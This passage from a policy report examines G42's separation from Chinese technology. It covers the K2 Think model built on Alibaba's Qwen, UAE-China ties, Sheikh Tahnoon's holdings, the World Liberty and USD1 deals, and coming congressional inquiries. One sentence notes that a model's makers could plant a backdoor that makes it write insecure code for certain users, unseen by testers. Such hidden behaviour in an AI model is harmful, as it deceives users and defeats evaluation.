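| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba, China |
| Worked examples for the first stage of training | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | A research group at Beike, a Chinese property company |
| Method for the second stage | GRPO, a way of rewarding correct answers | DeepSeek, China |
| Problems for the second stage | Guru, nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers | A team led by one of K2 Think's own authors |
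| Chips for the public service | Cerebras | United States |

The Chinese contribution was large. After the first stage, the model correctly answered 79.3% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The second stage, which used the team's own problems, improved its score by only about 5%. The researchers then set up the finished system to plan before answering, write three answers and pick the best.

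All the paper's listed authors work at MBZUAI. The joint launch shows that G42 was willing to put its name to a model built on Qwen, but not whether its engineers helped train it.

The university could have used its own model. In January 2025, *LLM360 K2* (2025) described a larger model that the university had trained from scratch. Cheng and colleagues chose Qwen because its size suited quick experiments and because Alibaba hadn't already trained that version for reasoning, so any improvement would be due to their own work. These are ordinary research reasons that would apply equally to any other laboratory.

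MBZUAI has since reduced its dependence on Alibaba. In December 2025 it released *K2-V2* (2025), which its K2 Team built from scratch as a base for later reasoning models. The team reports that the model beats Qwen2.5-72B and comes close to the much larger Qwen3-235B. Future versions of K2 Think therefore don't need to be built on Qwen, although the best Chinese open model in that comparison still performed better.

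"From scratch" means that the team didn't start from another developer's weights. It doesn't rule out training on text generated by a Chinese model, as K2 Think's developers did. Outsiders can check for such text in this case because the team has published the training data and history. They can also compare a published model's weights with Qwen's, since a modified model usually stays close to the original. The origin of an open model is therefore much easier to check than the contents of a data centre. Neither method works on a private model that G42 sells to an Emirati ministry.

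Neither G42's public pledges nor the reported Microsoft terms cover the use of a model that Alibaba trained in China and released for free, because this involves no Chinese equipment, investment or customer. G42 claimed in January 2024 that it had avoided "engaging" with Chinese companies on advanced technology, but downloading a free model would probably not count as engaging with the company that made it.

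It would also be strange for Washington to insist on a ban when American companies use these models. Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's models on its cloud since January 2025. A downloaded model doesn't send user data to China unless somebody connects it to a Chinese service. The main security risk is that its makers could have trained it to behave badly in rare circumstances, for instance by writing insecure code for certain users, and testers might never trigger the fault.

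Publishing K2 Think also made know-how from the UAE available to China. The team released the model's code and weights, so Alibaba or Huawei can study the improvements without permission. US export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has published, so G42 can legally share quite advanced work with Chinese companies if it makes that work public.

### Can G42 stay separate?

The most direct link between G42 and the state's China policy is Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, sits on G42's board and is the UAE president's special envoy to China. In October 2026 he met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing and called China "a trustworthy and reliable partner", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets special envoy of UAE president* (2026). His job as envoy is to improve relations with China, so such remarks are expected and not improper, but he also helps oversee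 G42's break with China.

G42 also shares networks and workers with the rest of the country. Its data centres need e& to carry their traffic, and its cloud business hires from the same small pool of engineers as the phone companies and government agencies. Many of those engineers have worked with Huawei equipment. A contractor might service Huawei switches for du and visit a Khazna site on the same day. G42's ban on Chinese nationals wouldn't stop that contractor, so G42 would have to rely on encryption and supervised visits.

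The UAE government is G42's customer and effectively its owner. If a ministry keeps its records on Huawei machines and asks Presight to analyse them, G42 could copy the records across on a checked disk, which is slow, or connect the two systems, which is convenient but less safe. G42 would find it harder than most suppliers to refuse an insecure request, because its chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser.

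There is a good case that the UAE's trade with China doesn't make G42 a security risk. Nearly every American ally trades heavily with China, and Washington doesn't treat German factories as security risks just because Germany sells cars in Shanghai. Selling crude oil to Chinese refiners doesn't give them access to G42's servers. Even Huawei equipment in a phone network need not matter if G42 encrypts all data before it leaves the building. A government that wants access to both markets also has a strong reason to keep them separate, since one serious leak could shut it out of the American one.

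That seems right for trade, energy and most investment. It is less convincing for military cooperation and government data, because the people who would have to enforce the separation there might also want an exception. An exception could look like the alleged transfer of missile software to Huawei.

### What Pax Silica asks of the UAE

The UAE joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains, on 14 January 2026. Its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, signed the declaration in Abu Dhabi with Jacob Helberg. According to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*, Al Hajeri expected membership to bring access to technology, speed up American approval of Emirati investments and confirm that the UAE was a trusted partner.

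The article details what the UAE hopes to gain but mentions no duty to remove Chinese equipment or stop buying it. The quoted parts of the declaration refer to resilient supply chains and "trustworthy systems", terms a government could interpret in many ways. Three months after signing, the UAE was making technology agreements in Beijing. Membership makes a public return to Huawei more embarrassing but doesn't seem to forbid it.

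Some Emiratis describe the choice as more final than that. Obaid AlZaabi, a political and AI analyst, said in i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026) that Washington had insisted on exclusivity in AI: "So the UAE had to pick — and we picked the United States." He is probably right about the large data centres, but K2 Think shows that the exclusivity didn't extend to models.

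### How the war with Iran changed the calculation

The war that began in early 2026 brought the UAE closer to Washington and showed how dangerous that position could be. *两枚导弹惊动海湾，阿联酋走出了最矛盾的一步棋*, by the Chinese commentary account 洞见全球 (2026), cites an official Emirati count of nearly 3,000 missiles and drones that Iran aimed at the country between March and May. The UAE appears to have hit back. The Drift's *Brothers in Arms* (2026) recounts reports that Emirati aircraft bombed an Iranian oil refinery on the island of Lavan in April. The UAE's foreign ministry has declined to discuss the reported strike directly.

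This cooperation apparently helped the UAE win the July chip rule. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, also links the two. If the cooperation did help, the UAE has learned that it can get chips by being a useful ally, which gives G42 less reason to think its access depends on staying away from Huawei.

Emirati policy towards Iran also changed quickly. In June, after weeks of attacks, the UAE agreed to unlock billions of dollars for Tehran, according to four sources cited in *Exclusive-UAE to unlock billions of dollars for Iran, sources say* (Mills, Rashad and Ghaddar, 2026). On 19 August, after new attacks, it suspended all trade with Iran, a step that *UAE-Iran trade relationship becomes key test of Trump’s wartime strategy* (Al-Monitor, 2026) connects to American efforts to put economic pressure on Tehran. Even so,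 the UAE has tried to keep channels to Iran open while strengthening its military ties with the US and Israel, according to *UAE Seeks To Ease Tensions With Iran While Deepening Military Ties* (RFE/RL). A government that can reverse a major commercial policy in ten weeks could also reverse G42's break from Chinese technology if its security seemed to require it.

Public frustration with the United States is mild and mostly concerns dependence. Gargash told a forum in September that the UAE was building new export routes so that its trade wouldn't be held "hostage" by the war between the US and Iran (Reuters, *UAE says its energy exports will not be 'held hostage'*, 2026). A day later, *The Iran war tested the Gulf's multipolar strategy* (Al Ketbi, 2026), an opinion column in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, argued that the war had tested but not ended the Gulf's policy of working with several great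 powers. It called for "genuine autonomy" as the next step. This concern about dependence and the earlier complaints about slow chip licences and changing American demands give Emirati officials reason to want a second supplier.

China hasn't used the war to become an alternative protector. The Levant Files notes that Beijing has offered no security guarantee and vetoed a Security Council resolution on protecting Gulf shipping, although it later condemned Iran's strikes on Gulf states.

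Chinese technology may even have helped Iran aim its missiles. The Financial Times, citing leaked Iranian documents, reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in late 2024 and used it to watch American bases before and after strikes. *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*, Reuters' account in Prothom Alo, lists sites in Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Bahrain and Iraq, but none in the UAE. China's foreign ministry called the story untrue, and Reuters couldn't verify it.

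If the report is accurate, a Chinese company sold Iran the means to target the UAE's neighbours. Abu Dhabi still prepared for another joint air exercise with China in August and sent Al Mubarak to praise the country in October. The UAE seems to treat Chinese help for Iran as a problem to manage within the relationship, much as Washington treats the UAE's dealings with China.

### When Huawei would become attractive

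G42 probably wouldn't buy Huawei's AI chips in quantity unless it lost much of its American supply and a Chinese chip was good enough to replace it. It could lose that supply as early as April 2027, when its approval expires.

A Chinese replacement for Nvidia's chips is less likely to be ready. Huawei plans to sell its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, and the company tries to make up the difference by linking many of them into large clusters. This approach could suit the UAE better than most countries, because it has money and energy to spare for the extra chips needed to do the same work.

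G42 would need a great many Huawei chips to replace Nvidia's. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei's recent bid to equip Egypt's state data centres was for 2,008 Ascend chips. G42 has received approval for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. If one Ascend chip did half the work of a GB300, a ratio invented for illustration, G42 would need 70,000 Ascend chips to replace that many GB300s, about 35 times the number in the Egyptian bid. Huawei also has to supply customers in China, where American export controls have left companies short of Nvidia's chips.

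Buying from Huawei could itself cause legal trouble. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate US export rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that Malaysia is nevertheless considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project. If Malaysia goes ahead and Washington does little, the warning will look weaker to Abu Dhabi. Even then, G42 would be risking much more than Malaysia, including its Nvidia supply and its business with Microsoft and OpenAI.

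The UAE may gain more from threatening to buy Huawei's chips than from buying them. When Huawei bid in Egypt, the State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Emirati officials will have noticed, and if BIS delays G42's renewal, they could invite Huawei to quote for a data centre without intending to build it.

A partial return to Chinese technology is more plausible than a full one. e& or a government agency could buy a few thousand Ascend chips to run Chinese open-weight models for public services, while G42 kept only American technology in its own buildings. Open models make this easier because users can move them to different hardware without the developer's permission, whereas OpenAI decides where its models run.

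## Sheikh Tahnoon's business network and its interests

Sheikh Tahnoon could probably send G42 back to Chinese suppliers with little more than his brother's consent. Nobody else in Abu Dhabi looks able to stop him, so the main restraint is that his companies would lose a great deal in the United States. But one of his American deals, a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, has made G42's chips a partisan issue. The Democrats investigating that firm take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

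### His offices and companies

Sheikh Tahnoon has been the UAE's national security adviser since 2016 and a Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023. He also chairs or runs several companies and funds that could help G42 change direction.

| Organisation | His position | Relevance to G42 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Royal Group, a private firm | Runs it | Parent of G42 and main shareholder of IHC |
| International Holding Company (IHC), a listed conglomerate | Chairman | Linked to Lunate, which took over G42's Chinese fund |
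| MGX, a fund for AI investments | Chairman | G42 helped to establish it, and it invests in Khazna |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund | Chairman | About $790 billion of state money |

Press estimates of the money he oversees range from $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The Investment Authority, which belongs to the emirate, holds more than half of that, so the figure reflects his influence more than his wealth.

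If G42's engineers wanted to buy Huawei's AI chips, Sheikh Tahnoon could approve the purchase as chairman and assess its risks as national security adviser. He would also be the person American officials called to complain. In most countries different people hold these jobs, and one of them might object. This concentration of power probably helped G42 drop Huawei quickly, and it could let G42 return to Huawei just as quickly.

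### Who in Abu Dhabi could stop him

The president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, could overrule his brother or replace him. Everyone else has much less power.

Minority shareholders have some rights in the listed companies. At Presight, for example, investors other than G42 own about 31.5% and could block a merger by voting together, because Emirati company law requires 75% of the votes for major changes. But a company doesn't need a shareholder vote to choose its server supplier. G42 itself is private and hasn't disclosed whether Microsoft or Silver Lake can veto anything. Their representatives could resign from G42's board in protest, which would be one of the few early warnings outsiders might get.

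Emirati judges are unlikely to rule against Sheikh Tahnoon, the president's brother, and the UAE's parliament has only an advisory role. Abu Dhabi Global Market has separate courts that apply English common law, and a shareholder could sue a company registered there. But the shareholder would need a legal claim of its own, and G42's promises to the US Commerce Department don't obviously provide one. Financial regulators can punish a listed company for hiding information, but they answer to the same government.

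The local press rarely investigates the ruling family. Foreign news organisations revealed the Lunate transfer, the missile intelligence and the cryptocurrency stake, each months or years after the event. The bodies with real power over G42, mainly BIS and Microsoft, are also foreign.

### The World Liberty stake

Donald Trump, the property developer Steve Witkoff and their sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024. Witkoff later became Trump's Middle East envoy. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company called Aryam Investment 1 agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee connect Aryam to Sheikh Tahnoon. They report that two companies with that name, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi, appeared about a week after Witkoff travelled to the UAE, where he met the sheikh.

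The price valued World Liberty at about $1.02 billion, although the company reportedly had no product yet. Eric Trump signed the agreement, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026). Citing the Wall Street Journal, the article says that about $187 million of the first $250 million payment went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs. At least 87% of the payment therefore went to the two families rather than to the business. Investors often buy shares from a company's existing owners in this way.

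After the deal, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. A third G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. The US president's family owned part of World Liberty, and his officials would decide whether G42 could buy the Nvidia chips it was seeking at the time.

The public learned of the stake on 31 January 2026, ten weeks after the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42. It isn't clear whether the officials who handled the licence knew about the stake.

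### How MGX paid Binance

The second deal involved a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer normally puts customers' dollars into safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and keeps the interest. In March 2025 MGX announced that it would invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. World Liberty revealed on 1 May that MGX would pay in its stablecoin, USD1. In outline, the payment worked like this:

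1. Someone paid World Liberty $2 billion in ordinary dollars for the same amount of USD1.
2. Binance received the tokens, and MGX received its stake in Binance.
3. World Liberty could earn interest on the dollars for as long as Binance kept the tokens and didn't cash them in.

Binance's digital wallets still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. A Bloomberg estimate quoted by the Senate staff says that, at 4% interest, the dollars behind those tokens would earn $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family. If World Liberty divided this income by shareholding, Aryam would be due about $39 million. MGX would then have been sending business to a company in which its chairman's network had the largest stake.

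Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said that MGX chose to use USD1 and that Binance gave the token no special treatment, FintecDaily reported. That may well be true of the payment, but World Liberty's income also depended on Binance keeping the tokens afterwards. Teng used to run Abu Dhabi's financial services regulator, and by December 2025 Binance had its headquarters in the UAE.

### The "pay to play" allegation

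The Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that American decisions since the investment "raise the possibility of an unprecedented 'pay to play' scheme". They list ten policy actions that they say benefited the UAE. IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) covered the allegation on 24 June.

Some items on the list are stronger than others. The stronger ones include the approval of G42's chips and two decisions that helped Binance. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, dropped a lawsuit against the exchange in May 2025, weeks after World Liberty announced the MGX payment. Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, that October. A weaker item is the decision to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule, which eased chip exports to much of the world. The tenth item is G42's own announcement of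 its plan to monitor its chips, which was not a favour from Washington. The staff wrote too early to include the July 2026 export rule, which probably helped G42 more than anything on the list.

We also can't tell from the order of events what would have happened without the money. According to TNW, when Democrats raised the stake at the February hearing, Jacob Helberg of the State Department replied that they were assuming the UAE had obtained technology it couldn't otherwise have had. He said this was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips.

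Some evidence supports Helberg's argument. Since 2023, Biden's officials had been offering G42 access to chips in return for changes. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved roughly as many chips for Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company, as for G42, according to Just Security. The Senate staff don't allege that Humain had bought into World Liberty, though the Trump family has business interests in Saudi Arabia too. But Helberg addressed only whether the UAE would have got chips. He didn't explain why it got them so soon or in such numbers, and in July the administration gave the UAE better terms than Saudi Arabia or Israel.

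World Liberty and the White House deny any conflict of interest (IBTimes UK, *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions*, 2026). The White House had also said in July that Trump had done nothing improper, after his financial disclosure showed nearly $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency earnings (Reed, *Democrats in Congress demand answers over Trump's $1.2 billion crypto earnings disclosure*, 2026).

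TNW wrote in September that no one involved had been found to have acted improperly, and that still appears to be true in early December. CREW's *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* (2026), published on 18 November, accuses Trump of breaking the Constitution by profiting from the presidency. This is a legal argument from a campaigning watchdog, not a ruling.

On 22 October J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder in Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued Trump, Steve Witkoff, World Liberty and its holding company on Circle's behalf. Greenberg argues that both Emirati deals violated the foreign emoluments clause, which bars federal office-holders from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. He is seeking damages, the return of the profits and disclosure of any other foreign cryptocurrency payments to Trump. World Liberty responded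 that it follows all US laws, according to *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026).

Greenberg faces two difficulties. The first is showing that Circle lost something, which means showing that MGX might otherwise have used Circle's stablecoin. The second is showing that the money came from a foreign state, which is hard because Sheikh Tahnoon has both public offices and private companies. Lawsuits over foreign spending at Trump's hotels during his first term ended without a final ruling on whether Trump had broken the clause.

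### Do these deals keep G42 away from China?

If G42 went back to Huawei, Sheikh Tahnoon's other companies could suffer. One of them, MGX, part-owns TikTok's American business and was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States. American regulators could delay MGX's next purchase, and in an extreme case the government could freeze its assets. These investments would be difficult to replace because China doesn't have a comparable group of AI companies for MGX to buy into.

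The $500 million World Liberty stake adds very little to this deterrent, since it is only about 0.04% of $1.3 trillion. The company is also in trouble, and Dye (2026), in the strongly critical opinion article *Trump's crypto side hustles go bust*, reports that it has been selling assets to prop up its token. Dye argues that its real product was access to Trump, and that this access has lost value since the midterms made him a lame duck.

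Influential people in the United States could also lose investment from the sheikh's network if Washington punishes G42. In 2024 a company in the network and the Qatari government together put $1.5 billion into an investment firm owned by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. The American investments therefore give the sheikh more to lose if Washington punishes a breach, but they may also make Washington less willing to punish one.

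The opposite argument is that G42's commitment depends on Sheikh Tahnoon and the Trump administration, and could fail when either changes. Just Security warned in July that the new export rule might be vulnerable if relationships in the region or the leadership in Washington changed.

But the bargain has already survived one change of US president. Biden's officials negotiated it and Trump's expanded it, although they gave different reasons. Abu Dhabi's ties to American AI companies also extend beyond Sheikh Tahnoon. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI signed four agreements there in early November, including one with Mubadala, which another brother of the UAE's president chairs. Whoever replaced Sheikh Tahnoon at G42 would still need American chips, but might feel less bound by his private assurances and might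 not know about all of them.

A change of administration in Washington seems more dangerous. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next administration might revoke the chip approvals if it decides that his family's profits from the World Liberty investment tainted them. If the investment was meant to secure G42's chip supply, it may have made that supply less secure in the long run. G42 could lose access to American chips even if it had kept every promise about China, and it would then have much less reason to avoid Huawei, whose chips may be considerably better by then.

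### What the midterms change

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate in November 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). PBS News reported that voters were angry about prices, the war with Iran and government corruption (*Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026). In July, Democrats had promised to use subpoenas to investigate Trump's finances if they won (Deese, 2026, *Democrats prepare Trump financial investigations after $2.2 billion disclosure*).

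In the minority, they could write letters and publish staff reports but generally couldn't force anyone to answer. From January they will chair the committees, so they can call hearings and issue subpoenas, which are formal orders to testify or produce documents.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who is about to chair the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, leads one of two inquiries that cover World Liberty. His inquiry began in May 2025, and one of its subjects is whether Trump-connected cryptocurrency firms took investments from foreign governments. The press release *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption* (2026) announced letters to World Liberty and Binance on 5 November. Blumenthal gave them until 4 January 2027 to hand over records voluntarily. After that, he wrote, the subcommittee would have to consider "alternative measures".

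In a letter on 18 November, House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Eric Trump to preserve his records for the new Congress. Robert Garcia signed it as the committee's senior minority member, so it was a warning and not yet an order. The letter covers Eric Trump's role at World Liberty but doesn't mention the UAE or Sheikh Tahnoon.

Subpoenas will work much better on some people than on others:

| Who has the evidence | Can Congress force them to provide it? | What it might show |
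| --- | --- | --- |
| World Liberty | Probably, after a court fight | Where Aryam's money came from, and whether directors discussed chips |
| Martin Edelman | Probably, though he may claim lawyer-client confidentiality | Dealings between G42 and World Liberty |
| BIS | In law, but the administration can stall | G42's licence conditions and compliance reports |
| Binance | Only in part, because its headquarters are in the UAE | Why it kept the USD1 |
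| Peng Xiao and Sheikh Tahnoon | Not while they stay abroad | What the sheikh expected from the investment |

If World Liberty refused to comply with a subpoena, the Senate could vote to ask a federal court to enforce it. That procedure doesn't cover federal officials acting for the government, so the Senate couldn't use it against BIS. Congress can also refer people for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, would decide whether to charge them.

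Export-control law gives Congress a better way to get BIS's files. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee, such as Senate Banking, is entitled to licensing information, and the full committee can publish confidential material if it decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Democrats can already ask for the files on G42, and in January they should also have the votes to publish them. That may be the public's best chance of seeing the conditions on G42's November 2025 licence.

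Trump's lawyers can delay much of this. House Democrats subpoenaed his accountants in 2019, and the following year the Supreme Court set a stricter test for demands for a president's personal records. The Democrats didn't publish their findings until January 2024. They found that foreign governments and their agents had paid millions of dollars to Trump's businesses during his first term (House Oversight Democrats, *Professionalized Corruption*, 2026).

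A similar delay would take the new inquiries past the end of his second term. G42's approval expires sooner, on 6 April 2027, about three months after the new Congress convenes. The committees probably won't have finished by then, but they could hold hearings before the deadline and ask Commerce officials what they checked about G42.

The new majority will find it harder to change the law. Trump has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Limits on chip exports have a better chance than most bills, because many Republicans support them too.

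The inquiries announced so far are mainly about corruption in Washington. Records from World Liberty might help explain how G42 got its chips, but they wouldn't show whether a Khazna building still contains Huawei servers or who is renting G42's computers. To learn that, a committee would have to ask BIS for G42's compliance reports and find out whether anyone had checked them.
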